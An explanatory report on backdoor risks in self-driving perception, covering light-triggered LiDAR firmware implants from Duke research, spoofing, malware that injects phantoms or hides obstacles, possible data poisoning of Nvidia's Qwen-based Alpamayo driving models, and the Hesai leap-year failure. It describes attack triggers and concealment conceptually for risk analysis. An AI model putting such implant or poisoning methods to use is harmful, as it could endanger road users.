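# Supply-chain and insider backdoor risks in the perception components of self-driving vehicles

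## What does a self-driving car see with, and who makes the parts?

A self-driving vehicle is a car, van or truck that steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. Its perception system is the set of sensors and software that turns light and radar echoes into a list of the objects around the vehicle. Most designs combine cameras, radar and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses. Every major developer except Tesla uses LiDAR, according to *Mapping a Trade Tool Kit for National and Economic Security*, a case study from the Washington think tank CSIS.

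Hardly any company makes all of these parts. The integrator, the company that assembles parts from suppliers into a working self-driving system, usually buys its LiDARs from a specialist and often starts its software from neural networks that someone else trained. It therefore depends on code that it did not write and often cannot read. Someone could have hidden a backdoor in one of those parts. A backdoor is harmful behaviour, deliberately planted, that stays inactive until a chosen condition, called the trigger, occurs. The trigger might be a date, a signal or a pattern in an image.

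### One pedestrian, from laser pulse to brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead. The LiDAR sends out a laser pulse, which reflects off the pedestrian's coat and completes the 60-metre round trip in about 200 billionths of a second. The sensor multiplies that time by the speed of light and halves the result to get the distance. A single pulse can return several echoes, for instance when part of the beam hits the pedestrian's shoulder and the rest carries on to a wall behind. Sensors commonly keep the two strongest echoes (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2026, *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*).

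The LiDAR's firmware, the software stored inside the device to run its hardware, turns echoes into measurements. It filters out noise and sends the remaining measurements to the car's main computer in data packets. The rest of the car normally receives only those packets, so if the firmware drops the points that came off the pedestrian, no later software can recover them from that sensor.

On the main computer, a driver (a small program that handles one type of device) unpacks the packets into a point cloud, the set of three-dimensional points that the LiDAR reports. The pedestrian is now a small upright cluster of points. A detection network, trained on many labelled examples, puts a box around the cluster and labels it "pedestrian". Sensor fusion then combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the scene, so the cameras and radar also affect whether the car registers a pedestrian.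 Further software tracks the pedestrian, predicts a walking path and plans a response, and a controller turns the plan into a braking command. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, uses much the same sequence as its standard model of a self-driving car.

| Stage | Usual supplier | What the integrator can usually inspect |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR optics and chips | LiDAR maker and its chip suppliers | Outputs only |
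| LiDAR firmware | LiDAR maker or its subcontractors | Outputs, sometimes a compiled binary |
| Driver software | LiDAR maker or integrator | Often source code |
| Detection network | Integrator, often starting from another company's model | Code and weights if open or in-house, otherwise a binary or outputs |
| Fusion, tracking and planning | Integrator or a driving-software company | Source code if in-house, otherwise mostly a binary |
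| Brakes and their controller | Specialist brake supplier | Outputs, plus safety documentation |

Contracts differ and few are public, so the last column is a rule of thumb. Hallyburton and Pajic, who work at Duke University, write that LiDAR firmware is proprietary, that third-party vendors often write it, and that integrators rarely inspect or control it. But David Li, chief executive of Hesai, the Shanghai company that leads the LiDAR market, told reporters that Hesai makes its firmware publicly available, so anyone can scrutinise it, as Quartz reported. These positions are closer than they sound, because manufacturers normally distribute firmware as a compiled binary, which is slow to analyse and can be understood with much less certainty than source code. Having a neural network's weights also gives only limited insight, since nobody can yet work out from billions of numbers everything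 the network will do.

Carmakers develop steering and braking under a functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, and put them behind authenticated data links that intrusion-detection software increasingly monitors. Hallyburton and Pajic point out that this protection does little against a false measurement. A working brake controller may never receive a command to stop because the pedestrian was lost from the data several steps earlier.

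Zhang and colleagues stress that a sensor error matters only if it survives fusion and the later modules and changes what the vehicle does. An unaffected camera, for example, may still detect a pedestrian that another sensor misses. How much this helps depends on how the integrator weights the sensors. Hallyburton and Pajic argue that many systems rely on LiDAR for the position and shape of obstacles even when cameras are present.

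### Backdoors, bugs and three ways in

A few extra lines in the LiDAR's firmware could delete person-sized clusters of points after a particular signal arrives. Those lines would be a backdoor, and the signal would be its trigger. The Duke researchers have built a working implant of roughly this kind in a test environment, with the sensor vendor's help.

A design weakness, by contrast, is an unintended flaw or a missing protection. In 2024 a faulty Hesai firmware update ran into a leap-year bug and froze all of the company's sensors on the same day, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon calls this Chinese firm a military company*. Li described it as a coding error that the company fixed within a day. The OECD's incident database entry *Hesai Lidar Malfunction Disrupts US Autonomous Fleets Amid National Security Concerns* (2026) says the disruption to several US fleets lasted over 24 hours,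 though an AI system wrote that summary. These accounts contain no evidence of intent. Someone watching only the car's data would have trouble distinguishing such a bug from a deliberate shutdown, because the sensor stops sending data in either case.

An insider is a person with legitimate access to a component's design, data, training, build or release. For example, an engineer who is allowed to approve new versions of the detection network becomes an insider attacker by using that permission to ship an altered one, without breaking into anything.

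There are three ways for a backdoor to reach the car, and they call for different kinds of trust.

- **A malicious supplier** plants the backdoor itself, whether for its own reasons or because a government orders it to. It controls the source code, the build and the official release, so the product arrives looking exactly as it should. The obvious objection is commercial: a company caught doing this would probably lose its export business. Li calls the threat fiction.
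- **A compromised supplier** is honest but has lost control of part of its product. Hallyburton and Pajic list several routes: a contract manufacturer that alters a board, a breached firmware vendor or update channel, and the calibration and maintenance interfaces that technicians use in the field. A rogue employee at the supplier belongs here too, from the integrator's point of view. The supplier's assurances may be entirely sincere and still wrong.
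- **An insider at the integrator** works downstream of the suppliers and can alter a part after it has passed every incoming check, or alter the software that combines the parts.

Public debate about Chinese LiDAR focuses on malicious suppliers, but backdoors can also come from a breach at a supplier's subcontractor or from the integrator's own staff, even if the supplier is honest or based in a friendly country.

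### Why an implant differs from a laser at the roadside

An attacker can also fire lasers at the LiDAR without tampering with the car's parts, so that false pulses drown out or imitate the real echoes. This is called spoofing, and it is the better-studied threat. For years researchers managed it only in laboratories or against vehicles moving at 5 km/h or less. Then Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), spoofed a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h, aiming from as far as 110 metres away. Their attack for hiding objects succeeded at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance at that speed. In a separate trial, they attacked a car controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system, and it failed to detect an SUV-sized object ahead.

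Spoofing works, but it is laborious. The team needed an infrared camera to find and follow the LiDAR and a precise motor to keep the laser on target, and they assumed a straight, flat road and a sensor at a known height. To hide an object, an attacker must keep the laser on the sensor, because the detection network could detect the object in any new frame. Newer LiDARs make spoofing harder by randomising the timing of their pulses or by marking them so that the sensor can recognise its own echoes. Sato and colleagues name two Hesai models among the sensors that mark pulses, and they had to design a new attack to get past the feature. Zhang and colleagues add that it remains difficult to fake an object within 5 metres of a modern sensor, where a phantom would most directly force hard braking.

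Hallyburton and Pajic describe an implant as a way for an attacker to spend resources once rather than on every attack. The attacker compromises a single firmware image, and the manufacturer copies it to every unit in a production run. The implant can then be activated across the whole fleet long after it has left the factory. Hesai's leap-year bug showed, by accident, how a firmware flaw can be copied across units in this way.

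The hard part is then the first step, getting the code in. The Duke work argues that plausible routes exist, but it doesn't measure how hard this step would be for an uninvited attacker, because the vendor gave the researchers technical support.

### A concentrated market

How far one bad firmware image could spread depends on how many vehicles share a supplier. Hesai puts its share of worldwide automotive LiDAR sales at about a third, but the figure depends on what is counted. Citing the market-research firm Yole Group, Hesai (2026) reports that it supplied 43% of the long-range LiDARs that went into passenger cars in 2025, and that Chinese suppliers together hold about 95% of the automotive market. In a stock-exchange filing, 禾赛科技's *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), the company also cites Yole when it claims 62% for robotaxis alone in 2025. Most of the 3.7 million LiDARs in Yole's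 passenger-car count for 2025 support driver assistance in cars that people still drive.

Hesai's rivals are mostly Chinese as well. In China from January to April 2026, Hesai had 35.0% of passenger-car LiDAR installations and Huawei 30.5%, according to Gasgoo's *Seyond Q2 LiDAR Shipments Surge 385%*. TechInsights (2026) expected Hesai, Huawei and a third Chinese company, RoboSense, to account for 83% of the world's high-resolution units in 2025. However, one type of programmable chip that LiDARs need comes overwhelmingly from two American manufacturers, Xilinx and Altera, according to CSIS.

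Price explains much of this. According to Quartz, Hesai says its LiDAR once sold for over $10,000 and now sells for less than $200. Hesai's accounts are roughly consistent with the current price. *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成* (刘, 2026) reported LiDAR revenue of 978 million yuan on 729,700 units for the third quarter of 2026. That averages 1,340 yuan per unit across cheaper and more expensive models, or about $200 at the exchange rate in the company's filing. Critics attribute the low prices to state subsidies, which Hesai denies.

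The Next Web reported that Hesai's sensors are used in the United States in robotaxis from Amazon's subsidiary Zoox, trucks from Waabi and Kodiak, and delivery vehicles from Nuro. Carmakers can also choose them for Hyperion, Nvidia's package of computers and sensors. All of this is lawful, although the Pentagon lists Hesai as a Chinese military company. US-made LiDAR is available, and CSIS found that Kodiak used only that for its military work. Makers of mass-market cars have fewer options. RJ Scaringe, who runs the American carmaker Rivian, has said that Chinese firms dominate affordable LiDAR and that Rivian is looking at making sensors in the United States, possibly in a joint venture with one of those firms.

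### Tracing a driving model to its source

Software has a supply chain too, and it can be harder to see. Nvidia's Alpamayo is a family of openly released driving models. Alpamayo 1.5, which came out in March 2026, uses video from several cameras and the car's recent motion to produce a path for the next 6.4 seconds and a written explanation of that path. A single network thus handles most of what the pedestrian example divided among detection, fusion and planning.

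In the model's public description, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), Nvidia says it built Alpamayo 1.5 on Cosmos-Reason2, its earlier model for reasoning about the physical world. Cosmos-Reason2 is in turn based on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model for images and text from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2*. The preceding version of Alpamayo also has a Qwen-type backbone, as Roh, Kim and Kim (2026) describe in *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models*. By their breakdown, the backbone holds about 7.6 billion of that version's roughly 11 billion parameters.

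Training data adds more suppliers. Nvidia trained Alpamayo 1.5 on 80,000 hours of driving video, three million partly machine-generated reasoning examples, and material from 17 named public datasets. An attacker could add or alter training examples in any of these sources, which is called data poisoning.

The origins of the newer Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter model from August 2026, are harder to trace. Nvidia based it on Cosmos 3, and *Cosmos 3* (NVIDIA, 2026) gives that model's origin only as "Cosmos Framework". The same document lists about 1.1 billion image and video captions that Nvidia generated with Qwen3-VL, so Alibaba's model contributed to the training material whatever the starting weights were. None of this is evidence of a backdoor in Qwen or in anything Nvidia built from it. But an integrator that downloads an American driving model may also be relying on Alibaba's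 training process, which it cannot audit.

These large models mostly do not drive cars themselves. Nvidia presents them as teacher models, which developers adapt and then distil by training a smaller model to imitate the larger one (GamesBeat, *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles*). A two-billion-parameter version, Alpamayo 2 Edge, is meant for Nvidia's in-car computer (凤凰网, *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作*, 2026). The first large customer may be Bolt, a European ride-hailing company that has chosen Nvidia's Alpamayo software for at least 25,000 Lucid robotaxis (Lambert, *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*, 2026). Bolt plans to start collecting road data in Madrid in 2027.

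## What can malicious firmware inside a LiDAR do?

Malicious firmware in a LiDAR can stop a vehicle, make it swerve around people who are not there, or let it drive into an obstacle it would otherwise have avoided. In work released in June 2026, Hallyburton and Pajic produced all three effects with an implant in a real sensor. They activated the implant from a distance with less than half a second of coded light.

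Ouster, the American vendor, helped put the code into the sensor in a closed test environment, so the experiment is much better evidence of what an implant can do than of how easily an attacker could install one.

### Routes into the sensor

Without the vendor's help, an attacker would have to compromise the LiDAR at the factory, through the firmware vendor or its updates, or through the interfaces technicians use in the field. According to Hallyburton and Pajic, changes made through those interfaces often receive less scrutiny than the main firmware does.

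The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that wants Chinese LiDARs out of critical American infrastructure, describes one such interface in *Laser Focus* (2024). Many LiDARs contain a small web server so that technicians can change settings from a browser. If the integrator has not secured the network around the LiDAR, an attacker might reach the settings page remotely.

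A cryptographic signature on the firmware does not block all of these routes. Someone at the firmware vendor can insert malicious code before the vendor signs the file, and the signature often does not cover calibration tables or configuration.

### Between the echo and the point cloud

The Duke implant runs inside the sensor, after the LiDAR has turned light into distances and before it publishes the point cloud. By then the sensor has already calculated the direction, distance and brightness of each echo, so the implant only has to change some of these values. Intervening earlier would require processing raw signals from the light detectors, which would take far more computing.

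The sensor then sends the altered measurements in the usual format and at the usual time, so a program that checks the packets' format and timing finds nothing wrong. The choice of detection network also makes little difference, because points have already been faked or removed when the data reaches it.

Malicious code is also easy to hide in LiDAR firmware. The firmware normally discards and corrects echoes, so a few added lines that discard more of them can look much like legitimate signal processing. The implant doesn't alter measurements until the trigger arrives, so the sensor passes any test of its normal performance.

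### Activating the implant with light

An attacker needs some way to activate the implant once the vehicle is in use, and Hallyburton and Pajic considered several. A date written into the code requires no signal, but the attacker cannot choose what will be around the vehicle on that date, and the implant may activate during testing. An implant triggered by a particular scene would have to interpret the surroundings continuously, which would use scarce computing power and might attract attention. A network message would require access to the vehicle's secured network.

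Light avoids these problems because a LiDAR constantly receives it in normal operation. In the Duke experiment, the attacker shone a coded signal from a handheld device. The sensor's ordinary processing registered the signal along with the real echoes, and the implant compared the result with patterns stored in its code. A match activated the implant and determined its effect.

The attacker uses the light only to activate the implant in the firmware, which then carries out the attack. Unlike someone spoofing the sensor, the attacker can stop transmitting once the implant is active. But the sensor sends the attacker no confirmation, so the attacker has to judge from the vehicle's behaviour whether the signal arrived.

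The signal had to last about 0.4 seconds because the trigger needed four turns of the sensor. The sensor, an Ouster OS1-128, rotates about ten times a second and faces the attacker only once per turn.

The researchers first tried this with the sensor on a tripod. Indoors, the trigger worked from about 150 feet (46 metres), whether they pointed the emitter at the sensor or bounced the light off a wall or ceiling. It also worked between floors through a stairwell. Outdoors, it worked from 200 and 300 feet (61 and 91 metres). They then mounted the sensor on a car's roof rails, where it recorded data but did not help drive the car, and drove past a person at the roadside. The implant activated at speeds up to about 35 mph (56 km/h).

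Hallyburton and Pajic write that all of their activation trials ultimately succeeded, but they do not give a success rate, and "ultimately" could mean that some trials took repeated attempts. The conditions they list are a selection chosen to show variety.

The researchers also report two weaknesses. The signal failed to get through the window of a commercial building, and in outdoor driving tests the implant sometimes activated with no signal from the attacker, which they attributed to random sunlight. A longer code with stricter matching would reduce accidental activations, but the attacker would have to transmit for longer and the sensor would have to receive more of the signal correctly. Accidental activations could also expose the attack, because someone would probably investigate if sensors across a fleet began to misbehave on sunny days.

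### Phantom people

The implant could add points in the shape of a person, which the researchers call injection. To test whether perception software would classify these points as a person, they adapted an existing detection network to recognise people, using 7,438 labelled scans from 44 indoor recordings. They then ran it on two recordings of attacks.

In the first recording, the network detected the phantom in every frame in which it was walking. In the second, longer recording, it detected the phantom in 6,148 of 8,006 frames, or 77%. The phantom's mean confidence score was 0.35 in one recording and 0.37 in the other, while the median for real people in the same recordings was 0.21. Comparing a mean with a median is rough, but the phantom was evidently not a borderline detection.

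The phantom also had a realistic density of points for its distance. Laser beams spread out as they travel, so the points on a nearby person are closer together than those on someone further away. The phantom's points were 1.3 cm apart at 2.0 metres, and those on real pedestrians were 2.3 cm apart at 3.7 metres, so the ratio of spacing to distance was nearly the same. A filter that looked for unnaturally dense or sparse clusters would have had little basis for flagging the phantom.

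This test was narrow because the researchers trained the network themselves, on indoor scenes and only to detect people. They present the result as a check that a phantom can survive one stage of perception. A robotaxi's own detector might do better or worse.

### Three attacks on a working vehicle

The next test used a real autonomous vehicle running its normal driving software. Hallyburton and Pajic describe it as a deployed "tactical" vehicle that follows a route of GPS waypoints. It carried the same model of LiDAR, with the implant, and unmodified cameras. The attacker sent the trigger from about 100 feet (30 metres) away.

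The implant forced the LiDAR into an error state, and the sensor stopped publishing its point cloud. The vehicle made an emergency stop, although the path ahead was clear. Its health report showed only that a sensor had stopped sending data, so an operator would have had no obvious reason to suspect an attack.

**Injection.** The implant added person-shaped clusters of points across the vehicle's path. It left an empty shadow behind each one, as a solid body would in LiDAR data. The vehicle tried to drive around the false people, but the implant kept adding more, and the vehicle abandoned its mission.

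**Suppression.** The implant removed the echoes from the area ahead, including those from a traffic barrel. The vehicle continued forward and hit the barrel.

Hallyburton and Pajic class the first two outcomes as fail-safe because the vehicle stayed intact, but both would still carry some danger on a public road. Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, note that emergency braking for a false object may injure passengers.

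Suppression is the most worrying of the three, because the vehicle could respond safely to a dead sensor but not to one that left something out. Echoes often go missing for ordinary reasons, so a vehicle that stopped for every missing echo would hardly move. As Kim and Kaur explain, light may pass through a transparent surface, a material may absorb it, or the target may be out of range, and the LiDAR treats all of these as empty space.

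The cameras worked normally throughout, and the vehicle combined their images with the LiDAR data. The researchers did not examine the vehicle's internal algorithms, but they infer from its behaviour that the software relied mainly on the LiDAR to locate nearby obstacles. This would explain why the cameras did not prevent the collision.

Hallyburton and Pajic showed each effect once, under supervision, so the tests establish that the effects are possible but give little evidence of how reliably an attacker could repeat them. Outsiders cannot check the vehicle tests closely, because a partner's confidentiality terms keep the video private and the researchers withheld the firmware to prevent misuse. A robotaxi with radar and several LiDARs might have reacted differently from this vehicle. The researchers tested no specific defence, so their view that filters and sensor fusion offer poor protection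 is an argument supported by results from a single vehicle.

Hallyburton and Pajic state that they added the backdoor by hand to a test version of the firmware, and that it is not evidence of a vulnerability in the products Ouster sells.

### How much can malware do with LiDAR data alone?

An implant in a LiDAR has very little information. It has no camera images or map, and it may not even have a record of the sensor's mounting height. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study from the same group, examined how much harm malware could do under these restrictions.

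The sensor's geometry fixes the laser direction of every measurement in a LiDAR packet in advance, so the malware could alter a distance, delete it, or add one where there had been no echo, but it could not choose new directions. The altered data also had to pass simple checks on the number of points and the timing of the packets.

Even so, the malware could estimate the sensor's height from the echoes off the road. It could also look for objects with a small detection network, but the network had a true-positive rate of only 57% and produced many false detections. An attacker does not need to recognise every object, though, and by following objects over several frames and waiting for a clear case, the malware picked a real object as its target 95% of the time.

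Hallyburton and colleagues tested five attacks. One adds a phantom object that rushes towards the vehicle. Two replay a few seconds of recorded data, forwards or backwards. On a fairly straight road, playing the data backwards avoids a sudden jump at the start because objects retrace their paths. A fourth replaces an object's points with background.

The last attack, frustum translation, moves an object's LiDAR points closer or further away along the line of sight. A flat camera image shows an object's direction much more reliably than its distance, so the false position still lines up with the object in the image, and the data from the two sensors appear consistent.

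Two of these attacks were tested in a simulator on Apollo 7.0, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo was combining LiDAR and camera data. The phantom caused an unnecessary emergency stop, and the backwards replay led to a crash into a stationary car. Neither attack required the malware to identify objects in the scene.

All five attacks were then run on 36 scenes from KITTI and 135 from nuScenes, two public datasets of recorded drives. The table gives the share of scenes in which an attack made the software register more danger than there was.

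| Attack | LiDAR only (KITTI / nuScenes) | LiDAR with ordinary camera fusion (KITTI / nuScenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom object | 97% / 100% | 56% / 36% |
| Forward replay | 33% / 31% | 44% / 31% |
| Backward replay | 36% / 32% | 44% / 23% |
| Shift along the line of sight | 65% / 67% | 60% / 57% |
| Object removal | 5% / 5% | 5% / 14% |

Adding cameras helped a lot against the plain phantom and hardly at all against the shift along the line of sight. (A redesigned form of fusion, which the team also tested, did much better.)

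The low figures for object removal are misleading because the measure counts only nonexistent dangers, so a vehicle that has lost track of a real one scores as safe. The number of additional objects the software missed is a better guide. On KITTI, removal made the LiDAR-only design miss an average of 0.49 more objects per frame, compared with 0.06 for the design with cameras, so the cameras recovered most of what the malware had hidden in that test. The Duke vehicle hit its barrel even though its cameras were working, and the most likely reason for the different result is that the two systems weigh their sensors differently.

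A further test shows why a LiDAR is a better target than a camera. Hallyburton and colleagues added errors to the inputs of a published fusion method. Large errors of about 100 pixels in the camera detections barely affected how well the method tracked objects, but errors of about half a metre in the LiDAR detections made its tracking much worse.

None of these experiments used a physical LiDAR or vehicle. In the Apollo tests, the researchers intercepted the data between the simulated sensor and the driving software. They explain that suitable sensors cost over $30,000 each, a serious obstacle for a university group. They also acknowledge that a LiDAR may lack the hardware to run a detection network as malware, so attacks that must detect a particular object are less certain to work than the phantom and replay attacks.

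The 2026 experiment partly resolved this doubt by running injection and suppression inside a real sensor. In the collision test, though, the implant removed echoes from the whole area ahead, which is easier than finding and erasing a single object.

### Could a satellite disable a city's sensors?

FDD described a light-activated implant in December 2024, about eighteen months before the Duke researchers released their results. It suggested that someone could activate malware with a handheld laser, and that the light would not need to hit the sensor directly. Both turned out to be true of the Duke implant.

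FDD also claimed that a satellite could disable compromised LiDARs across 60 square kilometres, an area the size of Manhattan, in 0.3 seconds. The estimate assumes a beam 5 metres wide at ground level and a laser that fires 10 million pulses a second. The trade publication Airforce Technology summarised the claim.

A spot 5 metres across covers about 20 square metres, so it takes about 3 million spots to cover 60 square kilometres. The laser fires 3 million pulses in 0.3 seconds. The claim therefore holds only if the beam moves to a new spot after every pulse and one pulse is enough to activate the implant.

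The Duke trigger needed about 0.4 seconds at each spot, so 3 million spots would take about 14 days of continuous transmission. A satellite in low orbit passes over a city in minutes, and the cars would move during those 14 days.

FDD considers a simpler trigger, in which malware reacts to a hostile code like those newer LiDARs use to mark their own pulses. If a sensor could recognise that code within a millisecond, the satellite would need about 51 minutes. Reducing that to 0.3 seconds would require a single pulse to be enough to trigger the malware.

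Even then, many sensors would probably miss a lone pulse, because a rotating LiDAR faces any given direction for only a small part of each turn. Reflections from several surfaces would make detection more likely, but the signal would be much weaker.

A simpler trigger also goes off by accident more often. If a LiDAR takes a million measurements a second, and stray light has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching the trigger in each one, the implant would activate by accident about every 17 minutes. Requiring the trigger to match over several turns of the sensor makes accidents far rarer, but the attacker must again transmit for tenths of a second. The Duke trigger needed four turns, and sunlight still set it off occasionally. A custom receiver chip might recognise a long and distinctive code in a single measurement, which would ease this trade-off, but neither FDD nor the Duke researchers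 demonstrated one.

An attacker could widen the beam instead. With a spot one kilometre across, the satellite would need to cover only about 76 places, and even the Duke trigger would take about half a minute. However, this would spread the same light over 40,000 times the area. Hallyburton and Pajic think a sufficiently powerful emitter, perhaps on an aircraft, could activate many sensors at once, since every compromised sensor that receives the signal will respond. But the longest distance they tested was 300 feet, and a satellite is hundreds of kilometres away.

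FDD cites two satellites as evidence that China already has the capability. One took laser measurements around Hawaii, and the other made a laser link with the ground. These examples show that Chinese satellites can send laser light to the ground, but not that one can sweep a city spot by spot, and they are irrelevant to whether any LiDAR contains an implant. The 0.3-second figure is best read as an ideal case in which every assumption favors the attacker. Someone with a handheld emitter near a particular vehicle is a much better-supported threat.

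An attacker could make every sensor fail at once by setting a trigger date in the firmware, without needing a satellite. Hesai's leap-year bug showed by accident that a date can do this.

### Backdoors in the chip itself

The Duke implant was software, so the sensor's maker could remove it by installing clean firmware. A hardware trojan, a backdoor built into a chip's circuits, would survive that. FDD warns that the custom chips in newer LiDARs, especially Chinese ones, could contain such trojans, hidden among millions of transistors.

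The idea of a chip trojan is technically sound. Hallyburton and Pajic cite 2016 work by Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues, who designed a malicious analogue circuit that stays dormant until a rare condition occurs and evades standard chip testing. But a chip trojan is harder for an attacker to use than malicious firmware, because the attacker has to add it before or during fabrication and cannot correct it afterwards with an update. It would probably be better suited to causing faults than to faking a convincing pedestrian crossing the road, which should take much more circuitry.

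A hardware trojan in a LiDAR chip is possible but has not been demonstrated. FDD gives no example of one. Hallyburton and colleagues name hardware trojans as one way to compromise a sensor, but they ran their attacks in software, and the 2026 implant was firmware.

Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy facility, is reportedly examining Chinese LiDARs for security vulnerabilities. *U.S. Government Lab Reportedly Probing Chinese Lidar Security Risks* (Gil, 2026) summarises a TechCrunch report that quoted unnamed sources. The sources said that one or more companies in the electric and autonomous vehicle industry are funding the work, but did not name them.

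## Has a backdoor ever been found in a driving sensor or model?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a deliberate backdoor in the sensors or neural networks of a self-driving vehicle in service. The Duke implant works, but the researchers installed it themselves in a test unit. The real failures on record look like accidents.

Even the critics with the strongest reason to name a backdoored sensor have not named one. FDD wrote its 2024 memo to argue for restrictions on Chinese LiDAR, and the memo describes several ways to plant malware in a sensor but cites no sensor in which anyone has found it. Its closest example is a warning from Estonia's foreign intelligence service that an unnamed Chinese LiDAR maker planned to send everything its sensors recorded on Estonian roads to a database in China, which would be serious but requires no hidden code. According to Quartz (2026),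 John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, speaks of a documented pattern of hidden access points in Chinese-made technology, but he is arguing from other products.

Hesai's defence also deals mostly with spying. Li told reporters that the sensors have no onboard storage, that the data they produce belongs to the customer, and that Hesai can't access it. Even if that is right, it doesn't rule out sabotage, because an implant like Duke's doesn't need to store or send recordings. It needs space for a little extra code, which any sensor that stores its own firmware has.

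### How much the silence is worth

The absence of known cases is probably weak evidence that no backdoors exist, because it seems unlikely that someone would have found one by now and published it. FDD points out that finding malware in a sensor would take serious penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the product, and that such testing is expensive and uncommon. A company that did find something might also prefer to deal with its supplier in private.

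An example with invented numbers shows how much the chance of discovery matters. Suppose you are 5% confident that a line of sensors contains a backdoor. If there was a 10% chance that the backdoor, if it existed, would have been reported by now, hearing nothing should lower your confidence to about 4.5%. If the chance was 80%, your confidence should fall to about 1%. For most driving sensors, the chance is probably closer to 10%, and it may be even lower for neural networks, because their weights are so hard to interpret.

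The lack of reported cases is better evidence that nobody has used a backdoor against a whole fleet than that no backdoor exists. If hundreds of robotaxis stopped at once, it would make the news within hours, and engineers would examine the firmware. But if an implant hid one obstacle and caused a single crash, investigators could mistake it for an ordinary perception error.

Hidden code has survived for years in other parts of the car. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software recognised an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. About 11 million vehicles worldwide had this software by the time the US Environmental Protection Agency exposed it in 2015. Researchers at West Virginia University found the first clue when they measured exhaust on the open road and got far higher readings than the official tests had. Their method worked because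 the cars polluted more in everyday driving, whereas a dormant implant in a LiDAR would work normally on the road as well until it was triggered.

### The leap-year failure

The closest thing so far to a fleet-wide attack on perception was a 2024 bug in Hesai LiDARs, of which FDD gives the fullest account. The firmware in two models, the Pandar 40 and the QT, did not account for 2024 being a leap year. When operators synchronised these sensors to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the sensors calculated timestamps that did not match the vehicles' own. The mismatch halted fleets in both China and the United States. It affected several hundred vehicles, and some fleets stood idle for more than 24 hours. Zoox was the first to alert Hesai.

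A wrong date matters in a LiDAR because a distance measurement is only useful if the car knows when the sensor made it. At 50 km/h a car moves about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so the software needs the time of each echo to work out where the car was and to choose the matching camera image. Driving software therefore commonly compares a sensor's timestamps with its own clock and rejects data that seems too old or from the future. A sensor that had lost track of the leap day would probably be wrong by 24 hours, though neither Hesai nor FDD gives the size of the error. An error that large could make the software reject every packet, leaving the car with no LiDAR data.

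On this account the sensors went on measuring. It was the vehicles that froze.

The Next Web was wrong to write in 2026 that the bug froze every Hesai sensor. The exaggeration dates from the day of the bug. Pandaily's *Hesai Technology Addresses Lidar Products Bug* (2024) begins with reports that all vehicles with Hesai LiDARs had lost their automatic driving functions. The most direct evidence is Hesai's reply that day, which Pandaily quotes. A company representative said that a software bug had affected two old mechanical LiDARs, both for "L4" vehicles, which operate without a human driver in limited areas. The AT128, Hesai's sensor for passenger cars, did not have the problem.

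FDD also counts two models, and unlike Hesai, it had no reason to play down the failure. Hesai's delivery figures are consistent with a small failure too. The company had delivered more than 300,000 LiDARs by the end of 2023, and several hundred vehicles, even with ten affected sensors each, would account for only a percent or two of those.

The two accounts disagree about the date. FDD says the failure happened at exactly midnight UTC on 1 March, which was 8 a.m. in Shanghai. But Pandaily reports that Hesai explained the bug on 29 February, before FDD says it happened. More likely, the failure began on 29 February, a date that does not exist in a calendar without leap years, and FDD's date is a day late.

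Hesai said it had found the cause and expected to fix the problem completely within 24 hours, and Li has since said that it did. FDD's figure of more than 24 hours for some fleets doesn't necessarily contradict this, because an operator still has to install and check new firmware on each vehicle before sending it back out.

### What an accident can show about sabotage

FDD considers the failure "almost certainly" unintended, but also treats it as a preview of what malware set to activate on a particular date could do. Both positions are reasonable, but the comparison to malware can easily lead people to suspect that the failure was deliberate.

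The bug is a good preview of a backdoor because an attacker who wrote a trigger date into the firmware would benefit from everything that made the bug spread and kept it hidden. The affected sensors ran code with the same flaw and took their time from the same reference, so they failed on two continents without anyone sending them a signal. Customers had no warning because the sensors worked correctly until that day. According to FDD, the outside organisations that had certified Hesai's products also missed the flaw.

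Sabotage is still an unlikely explanation for the 2024 leap-day failure. Leap-year mistakes are common in software, and this one appeared just when such a mistake would. A saboteur would have gained very little by stranding a few hundred robotaxis on an ordinary Thursday, and would have lost the backdoor as soon as Hesai corrected the code. An innocent bug would also have left the same evidence as a trial run disguised as a leap-year mistake, so the evidence gives no reason to prefer that theory.

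The accident is also an imperfect guide to how bad a deliberate version would be. It affected only sensors running the faulty firmware, and Hesai's passenger-car sensor kept working. An attacker who broke into one firmware project would face the same limit, but a malicious supplier could put the date-triggered fault into everything it sells. Recovery would differ even more. The fleets returned to work quickly because Hesai wanted to fix the problem and knew where to look. If the supplier were the attacker, the integrator would have to rely on that same company for the repair or replace the sensors.

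Fitting several LiDARs to each vehicle gives little protection here if one company makes them all. In 2024 two different models failed together, presumably because they shared the code that handles time. Some operators have since become more dependent on a single supplier. According to TechNode's *Hesai Technology secures over $40 million LiDAR order* (2025), Hesai won a contract worth over $40 million to be the exclusive supplier of long-range and short-range LiDARs to a major American robotaxi company, with deliveries due to finish by the end of 2026. An error in handling a date could disable every LiDAR on one of those vehicles, whereas a single broken sensor would leave the others working.

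### A power chip in 93,000 cars

A single part can also fail across a fleet without any software error. In August 2026 the Chinese carmaker Geely recalled nearly 93,000 vehicles in China over their RoboSense LiDARs. The OECD's *Geely Recalls Nearly 93,000 Vehicles Over AI LiDAR Malfunction*, another AI-written summary, reports that damage to a power chip in the sensor was impairing driver assistance.

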